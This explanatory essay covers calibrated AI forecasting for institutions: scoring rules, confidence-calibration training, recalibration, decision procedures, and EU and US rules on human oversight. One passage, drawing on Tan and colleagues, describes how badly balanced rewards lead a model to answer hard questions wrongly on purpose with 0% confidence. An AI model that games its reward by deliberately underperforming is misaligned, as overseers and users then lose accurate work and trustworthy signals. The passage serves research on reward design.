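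The Inquiry then overstated its own evidence. It wrote in its executive summary that modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording conveyed too much certainty, and added that the model had assumed that both the voluntary measures and the lockdown started a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week too late.

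## What a calibrated AI adviser should do

An official who learns that a forecast is uncertain still has to decide what to do. Suppose the health authority asks an AI adviser about its clinic and gets this reply:

> Close the clinic. There is a 98% chance that demand will stay low.

A calibrated adviser with the same data might reply:

> I recommend waiting a year before deciding whether to close the clinic. There is about an 80% chance that demand will stay low, and closing now is the better choice only if that chance is above about 93%. The model gave a figure of 98%, but demand stayed low in only 48 of the 60 past cases in which it was that confident. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 88%, but waiting is the better choice throughout that range. Closing the clinic is permanent, while the region could reverse a cut in opening hours. Waiting costs $2 million,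 and within a year patient registrations will show whether families are returning. None of the 60 cases involved a large new housing development, so the 80% estimate should be disregarded if the one planned nearby goes ahead. The recommendation should also be reassessed if a buyer will take the building only this year, because closing now could then be better.

The second reply is longer, but it still recommends one course of action. Some of its additions have much better evidence than others.

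### Checking the record where it matters

Researchers often summarise calibration in one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins, usually ten, and measure the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual frequency. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. From here on, "calibration gap" means this figure in percentage points.

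A small average calibration gap can hide a large error at the decision threshold. Suppose a model makes 900 forecasts of 50%, and half of those events happen. It also makes 100 forecasts of 95%, but only 75 of those events happen. The average gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points, but a region that closes clinics only when a forecast exceeds 93.3% would act on just the 100 overconfident forecasts.

Errors can also differ between groups of people. The Framingham model of heart disease, which its developers built on a mostly white population, overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, according to *Against reflexive recalibration*. It underestimated the risk for Indigenous Australians.

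Multicalibration means being calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) adapted a multicalibration algorithm to medical risk scores. Older methods need someone to list the groups, but *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. The method looks for combinations of features where the forecasts are too high or too low, corrects those forecasts, and repeats because one correction can upset another. It stops when further corrections no longer improve the forecasts on data held back for checking.

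In live tests, this method beat a simpler correction on 24 of 27 Meta models. On another Meta platform, it reduced the calibration gap for 86% of more than 120 models. But Meta can learn about small groups because it makes over a million of these predictions a second, while the health authority has only 60 past cases. If only ten of those were rural, the margin of error for rural clinics would be about 25 points either way, and the adviser should report that margin.

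The record should also match the forecast's time horizon. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting system that uses language models, outperformed a simpler system that tended to put most of its probability on one outcome, and its lead grew as the horizon lengthened from 7 to 60 days. A good record on one-week forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a forecast about next year is reliable.

### Chance and doubt about the model

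An 80% forecast of low demand can mean that demand stays low at four in five clinics like this one. It can also be the average of two equally well-supported models, one giving 98% and the other 62%. Either way, the region should wait, and waiting is worth $6 million.

Suppose a survey of local families would show which model is right. If the first model is right, the region can close the clinic at once, which is worth 9.2, and if the second is right, it can wait, which is worth 4.2. The average is 6.7, so the survey is worth up to $700,000. If the 80% had come from a single well-tested model, the region would have no such doubt to settle. An adviser should state the two kinds of uncertainty separately, because the institution may be able to reduce its doubt about the model before it decides.

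*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small additional model that turns a language model's forecast into a spread of possible probabilities. The average of the spread is the forecast, and its width shows how uncertain the forecast is.

An easier check is to ask the same question several times. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) did this with forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The forecasts typically moved by about 2 percentage points between runs, but a DeepSeek model's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials. Steady answers can still be wrong, as every model underestimated how often trials finish, forecasting 66% to 71% on average when the true figure was 75%.

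### When to give no forecast

Sometimes the evidence is too thin for a useful forecast. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule from Kalai and colleagues for when a model should decline to answer. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the user requires. If t is 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is exactly 90% sure would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points by answering, so it should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

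Forecasting needs a different version of the rule, because a forecast of 50% can be well founded, as with a fair coin. An adviser should decline to give its own forecast when it has no good reason to think it will beat the average rate for similar cases. It should then give that average, if it is known, and explain what evidence is missing.

A model that can decline to give a forecast also needs to be calibrated within each group, or it will decline in the wrong cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes how to apply multicalibration to such models. The institution's response also matters, because a lender that treats "no forecast" as a reason to refuse a loan will never collect the evidence the model lacked.

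An adviser can also name the conditions that would make its forecast unreliable, such as the housing development in the clinic example. Claude Opus 4.6's remark about a possible currency reform in Brazil did not improve its forecasts, but an official who read the remark could have watched for a reform.

### Alternatives and the cost of waiting

The evidence for setting out alternatives is weaker. None of the experiments described so far tested whether officials decide better when an adviser lists the other options, marks the reversible ones and explains what they could learn by waiting. The main argument for setting out alternatives is still the clinic example, in which a board that never hears that it could wait closes the clinic even when the forecast is calibrated.

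Ji similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that AI advice on life-changing decisions should acknowledge the limits of prediction. If the recommended path fails, Ji wants someone to acknowledge the alternatives it closed off and repair the loss where possible.

The list of options should include changing nothing, which the models in Siddiqui and Perera's call-centre simulations seemed reluctant to recommend.

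### Why honesty gets the best score

To train a model to behave this way, developers need a scoring rule that rewards it. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is proper. Let p be the true chance of an event and q the stated chance. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

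p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term by choosing a different q. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty. If the true chance is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.192 for stating 98%.

Squaring the error is essential here. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, then for an event with an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 80% would have an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while a forecast of 100% would have an expected penalty of only 0.2. A model trained on that rule would learn to present every likely event as certain.

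The logarithmic score, another proper rule, punishes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Two errors in the clinic examples were stating 98% when the truth was 80% and stating 99.5% when the truth was 98%. They did the region equal harm when the second clinic's closure had ten times as much at stake. But the extra Brier penalty is 144 times larger for the first error than for the second, while the extra logarithmic penalty is only about 23 times larger. Neither rule fully reflects the harm that small errors near certainty can do, but the logarithmic score comes closer.

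Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, 7 to 90 days ahead, and tested it on 965 others. These are the results for three of their five rules:

| Training | Calibration gap | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.0 points | 0.186 |
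| Logarithmic score | 4.3 points | 0.165 |
| Brier score | 5.7 points | 0.165 |
| A rule that gives most weight to forecasts near 50% | 9.5 points | 0.173 |

All the scoring rules are proper, but the last one left most of the calibration gap in place. The comparison used one training run per rule, so the small difference between the logarithmic and Brier scores could be due to chance.

### Training models to state their confidence

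Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so it does nothing to discourage confident errors.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a Brier penalty from this reward. If a model has a chance p of being right and states it honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability honestly.

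Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several passages, with some of the passages removed. Their method produced a calibration gap of 3 points, compared with 37 after ordinary training, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On mathematics, the gap was 10 points instead of 26.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. On six other tests, the model trained on the passages had an average gap of 21 points, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any training. A gap of 21 points is far too large for a decision with a threshold of 93%. Institutions can't expect to fix an overconfident model just by asking it to reflect. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, the gap on the original questions fell only from 37 points to 34.

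Developers have to balance the rewards for correctness and calibration. If they reward only calibration, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model this way, its accuracy fell almost to zero. They also tried doubling the Brier penalty in Damani and colleagues' reward. An honest model with probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so the model gets a higher reward by failing difficult questions on purpose. In one test, accuracy on the hardest questions was 10%, compared with 21% after ordinary training.

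An adviser that chooses which forecasts to offer could improve its calibration by avoiding the hard ones, but it can't do this if someone else chooses the events.

Even a good reward can fail if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to forecast the results of gene experiments, using the logarithmic score as the reward. The popular algorithm GRPO has a model answer each question several times, compares the scores, and divides the differences by their spread. Once the model's forecasts lean towards "yes", their scores vary more when the answer is "no". Dividing by the larger spread then weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

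The calibration gap was 29 points with this step and about 4 without it. Accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%), so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Later methods address other weaknesses. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model outputs while it is still reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds an earlier training stage that teaches the model to use a wide range of confidence levels, because a model that never expresses low confidence can't learn when low confidence is rewarded. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, which trains reasoning and confidence separately because the two aims can conflict.

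### Correcting a finished model

Developers or users can also correct a model's probabilities after training. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve that converts the model's probabilities into ones that better match past outcomes. In the cancer-trial test, the DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always stating the average completion rate. Platt scaling improved it to 0.148.

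A calibration correction works only while the model keeps making the same kind of error. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* found that standard corrections learned from other questions made calibration worse on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, although its own method still worked well.

A correction can also hide an underlying problem. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjusted the Framingham model for new populations without asking why it was wrong. Suppose a model predicts more heart attacks in one group than doctors record. Lowering the forecasts is right if the group really has fewer heart attacks, but if doctors are missing some, it could leave people untreated.

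Developers should test both training and corrections on events that happened after the model's training data ends, because the model may remember the outcomes of earlier events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) does this with questions from Kalshi. It isn't yet clear whether training or later correction works better for the same cost. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for tests that give both the same data, model and computing budget.

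### Calibrated and useless

A model that always forecasts the average rate is calibrated but useless for telling cases apart. In the test by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened. Forecasting 28.5% for every question would have given a calibration gap of zero and a Brier score of 0.285 × 0.715 = 0.204. The untrained model had a calibration gap of 11 points but a better Brier score of 0.186, because its forecasts partly separated likely events from unlikely ones.

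If an adviser gives 80% for every clinic, the region will wait every time. If the true chance is 98% at half of the clinics and 62% at the other half, telling the two groups apart would be worth an average of $700,000 per clinic, the same as the survey.

### The forecast trap

Even a model that tells cases apart and predicts accurately can lead to bad decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) simulated a fishery in which striped bass and cormorants eat three competing species of herring. The manager could count only the bass and cormorants, and had to fix fishing levels at the start. The goal was to protect the cormorants while catching bass and herring, with half the weight on conservation.

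Model A forecast both populations accurately well into the future. A manager who followed it would have seen both decline, as predicted, and achieved only 38% of the attainable utility. Model B's forecasts were too high for bass and too low for cormorants, and the actual numbers fell well outside its predicted ranges. But a manager who followed Model B would have achieved nearly the maximum utility.

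A simpler simulation with one species shows how this can happen. The best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest. One model's growth curve was far from the truth but peaked at the right stock size. The other followed the true curve closely but peaked at too small a stock, so its policy led to overfishing. The stock and catches stayed low, as that model predicted, so each year's data seemed to confirm the model.

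Boettiger then had the manager start with a 99% belief in the model with the right peak and learn from the data. After one round, the manager was almost certain that the other model was correct. Learning reduced the value of the harvest by 58% compared with using only the model with the right peak, and by 32% when the manager considered 42 models.

In the theory of option value, free information can't do harm on average if the decision-maker's possibilities include the truth. That condition wasn't met here, because none of the models the manager considered was the true one.

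The trap arose because the manager mistakenly believed that a depleted fishery was the best anyone could achieve, not because the forecasts were overconfident, so better calibration would not have prevented it. Boettiger suggests considering a wider range of models and choosing policies that do acceptably under many of them. Managers can also sometimes try something that no model recommends, such as a lower quota that would let the stock grow to a size at which the second model's forecasts fail. Such experiments aren't always worthwhile. The simulations show that the trap exists but not how common it is.

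An AI adviser should explain which options its forecasting record covers. Suppose a clinic opens only two days a week, and each year the adviser correctly forecasts that few patients will come. That record doesn't show how many would come if the clinic opened every day.

### Paralysis, blame and plain recommendations

Officials may fear that hedged advice will paralyse them, and it could if the adviser only lists doubts. In the clinic case, the adviser recommends one action and explains that the doubt about the true rate doesn't change the recommendation. Uncertainty can also be a reason to act at once, as it was for road managers facing a small chance of ice. To keep a delay from becoming permanent, the adviser should name a date and a result that would end it. For example, the plan could be to close the clinic next year if fewer than 500 patients have registered.

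Another objection is that hedging lets the adviser avoid blame. That is true of vague wording, because nobody can prove "demand may recover" wrong, but anyone with a record of outcomes can check a series of probabilities. Even with better wording, officials may still blame the adviser for their own decision.

Officials may also ignore the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues found that readers hardly noticed when a range doubled in width, which is a good reason to put the recommendation and the threshold first. But an adviser that officials follow more often isn't necessarily better. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who always follow a very accurate system will do well even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

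A well-informed adviser should sometimes be blunt:

> Close the clinic now. There is a 98% chance that demand will stay low, as it did in 98 of the last 100 cases like this one.

The overconfident adviser gave the same recommendation, but now the record supports it. If demand really stayed low in only 93.3% of such cases, the chance of a record this good would be about 3%. An adviser that said 80% to seem modest would lead the region to wait and lose an average of $1.4 million.

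## Procedures and laws that keep alternatives available

An institution can decide when staff see a forecast, what they write down, and how many cases they finalize at a time, even if it had no say in how its model was trained. The law mostly concerns whether a person can overrule the model.

### Judging first and keeping a log

The simplest safeguard is to have people record their own estimate before they see the model's. Suppose the health authority's managers put the chance of low demand at 70% on average, then see the model's 98% and settle on 95%. They have moved 25 of the 28 percentage points towards the model, so in practice the model's forecast is determining the decision. Without the first estimates, the authority would see only that its managers agree with the model.

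Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this procedure in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as one of three designs meant to make people think before relying on an AI's advice about meals. Together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most.

Making a judgement before seeing the machine's answer offers only partial protection. The West Point cadets and the pathologists described earlier did this, and some still switched from a correct answer to the machine's wrong one. The procedure also adds work, so a lender with thousands of applications a day might use it only on a random sample.

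The estimates are more useful if someone checks their accuracy later. The OECD's *BPA for policy implementation*, guidance for Italian civil servants, recommends stating "a 75% chance" of finishing on time rather than "a distinct possibility", then checking how often such forecasts come true. It cites a review in which events that people called 90% likely happened about 75% of the time, and a study in which civil servants became more overconfident with experience.

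For decisions that are hard to reverse, the log should also list the options open at the time, the one chosen, and the result that would lead the institution to reconsider. Reviewers can then see which options the institution gave up because of the forecast. When a forecast takes years to resolve, staff can also log shorter-term forecasts, such as how many patients will register within six months.

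### Imagining failure and planning exits

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed. Each member writes down why, and then the team discusses the reasons. The health authority could imagine that it is 2030 and the region badly needs the clinic it closed. If several people write "the new housing filled up", the authority knows what to monitor before it closes the clinic. It should also run a pre-mortem on waiting, in which it imagines that it still hasn't decided after five years.

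An institution can also set up a red team of people outside the project who challenge its assumptions and look for evidence against its preferred explanation. The advisory group that considered the ban on Maccabi's fans had nobody in this role.

Large projects can have fixed points at which officials must decide whether to continue. Without them, officials can keep a project going because of the money already spent. The OECD chapter describes an experiment in which 2,053 staff at the World Bank and 825 at Britain's Department for International Development read about a $500 million biodiversity project that a planned dam had made pointless. When 30% of the budget was gone, 40% of respondents chose to spend the rest, compared with 49% when 70% was gone.

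Fixed decision points won't help if officials expect more blame for cancelling a project than for letting it continue. Britain's National Audit Office reported that such decision points improved control of major projects, but the OECD rates the evidence for this group of practices as low to moderate. Few researchers have tested these practices experimentally in public administrations.

### Splitting cases between options

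Manski proposes "adaptive diversification" for institutions that handle many similar cases. An institution would divide the cases among the options while it is unclear which is best, and change each option's share as results arrive.

Suppose an employment office has a training course that gets 50% of people into work. A new course might get anywhere from 40% to 70% into work. Let s be the share of people sent to the new course. The office can fall short of the best choice in two ways:

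- If the new course achieves 70%, the office loses 20 points on everyone it left on the old one, or 20(1 − s) on average.
- If the new course achieves 40%, the office loses 10 points on everyone it moved, or 10s on average.

The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at s = 2/3. The office then falls short by at most 6.7 points, compared with 10 if it moves everyone and 20 if it moves nobody. If the first year's results narrow the range to 55–65%, the office should move everyone to the new course. If they narrow it to 42–52%, the same calculation gives a share of 20%.

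An overconfident forecast would prevent this learning, as it would with the lender's trial loans. If a model had forecast a range of 42% to 48% for the new course, the office would have kept everyone on the old one.

Giving two people with identical records different treatments raises a fairness problem, because one treatment will probably turn out to be worse. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand. Giving everyone the same treatment keeps them equal, but they all lose if it is the wrong one. Manski's argument is easier to accept for training courses than for loans or police stops.

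Splitting also requires results that arrive soon enough to affect later cases, and options that the institution can divide. A city can't divide a bridge this way, but it can make its decisions in stages, as adaptive pathways do.

### Hiring in order to learn

Li, Raymond and Bergman applied a related idea to recruitment in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020). Using applications for professional jobs at a large American company, they compared the recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of several algorithms. The company rejected most applicants based on their résumés.

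The conventional algorithms picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger when its data included few similar people. For example, an applicant with a predicted chance of 20% and a bonus of 2 points scores 22, while one with 17% and a bonus of 8 scores 25 and gets the interview. The result of the interview then improves the predictions for similar applicants, and their bonus shrinks.

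The candidates the exploring algorithm chose were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. It also raised the share of Black and Hispanic people among those selected from about 10% to more than 20%. The conventional algorithms improved on the recruiters' hiring rate too, but cut that share to about 5% or less. The study shows that a system that gives weight to learning can find better candidates than the company's recruiters did. Its clearest advantage over the conventional algorithms was in the makeup of the group it selected rather than the average hiring rate.

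The company did not use the algorithms to make real decisions. Li and colleagues knew the outcomes only for people whom recruiters had interviewed, and estimated the rest, partly by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. Their main measure was whether the company hired someone, not how well that person did the job.

Institutions can also explore while limiting their mistakes. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, describe a method that relies on the model for types of people with many recorded outcomes, and deliberately approves some of the others. The institution sets the largest share of approvals that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose a lender sets this limit at 15% and makes 1,000 loans, 900 of them to familiar types of borrower who default 10% of the time. Those 900 loans produce 90 defaults, so the lender can accept up to 60 among its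 100 exploratory loans. On two standard datasets, one about incomes and one about credit, the method found more suitable people in every group, with only a small loss in overall performance.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that score people for credit, screen job applicants or assist the police. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance.

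Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

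Neither article requires calibrated probabilities or a list of alternatives. The duty to have competent overseers may keep some expertise in an institution, but a lender could comply and still dismiss most of its loan officers. Article 15, in the 2024 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires suppliers to reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning. It mentions backup plans as one way to make systems robust, but a backup plan can keep a service running without preserving the choice to abandon the model.

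The Act also leaves out many of the decisions that are hardest to reverse. A forecast that leads a region to close a clinic or build a railway would probably not count as high-risk, because it doesn't assess individuals or control a safety function.

### The SCHUFA ruling

EU data protection law already restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

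The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Such decisions are allowed only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. If they are based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The ruling considers how much influence the score has, as well as who signs the refusal. A lender that recorded its officers' judgements before they saw the score would have good evidence of that influence. But the ruling does not require the score to come with a calibrated range, or the lender to keep another way of assessing applicants.

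### American guidance for banks

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It comes closer to addressing calibration than the EU rules do. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened, and considering recalibration or redevelopment if the model's errors persist. It also describes "effective challenge", a review of the model by experts with enough independence and influence to force changes.

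The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced guidance on model risk in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks don't have to follow the guidance, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. The bulletin also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models.

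On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use "Super Intelligence", its new term for AI, including in credit decisions. It applies mainly to the generative systems and agents that the April guidance left out. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that reversibility is one factor in classifying a system's risk and deciding how much human involvement it needs. Banks may also test how they would suspend a system and fall back on another process. Of these rules, the framework comes closest to preserving alternatives, but it sets no enforceable requirements either.

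| Rules | Human review | Calibrated uncertainty | Preserving alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required for high-risk systems | Not required | Only the power to override or stop the system |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Available on request for many automated decisions | Not required | Not required |
| US model-risk guidance | Recommended for the model, not each decision | Comparison with outcomes recommended | Not required |
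| OCC framework for examiners | Suggested according to risk | Not required | Reversibility and fallback suggested |

### Whether a human reviewer is enough

Human review can look effective while barely reducing the number of errors. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If reviewers correct half of those errors but wrongly overrule 5% of the 900 correct answers, they remove 50 errors and add 45, leaving 95.

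In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued more broadly that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter also objects that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

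*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, questions how anyone could enforce the Act's duty to enable awareness of this bias. It also argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. A loan officer who has completed a course on automation bias may still have three minutes per application and a manager who questions every override.

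The main reply is that these faults come from badly designed review. In the credit experiments, people sometimes improved on a model when they had information it lacked or could see the reasons for its recommendation. Front-line officials told Snow that they rarely simply deferred to their tools. Review also has purposes other than accuracy. It lets an applicant tell a person about a new job or a mistake in the records, and hold someone responsible for the decision.

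Green would instead require the institution to justify its use of the algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. An institution could gather some of that evidence by mixing past cases where it knows the model was wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work. It should also include cases where the model was right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.
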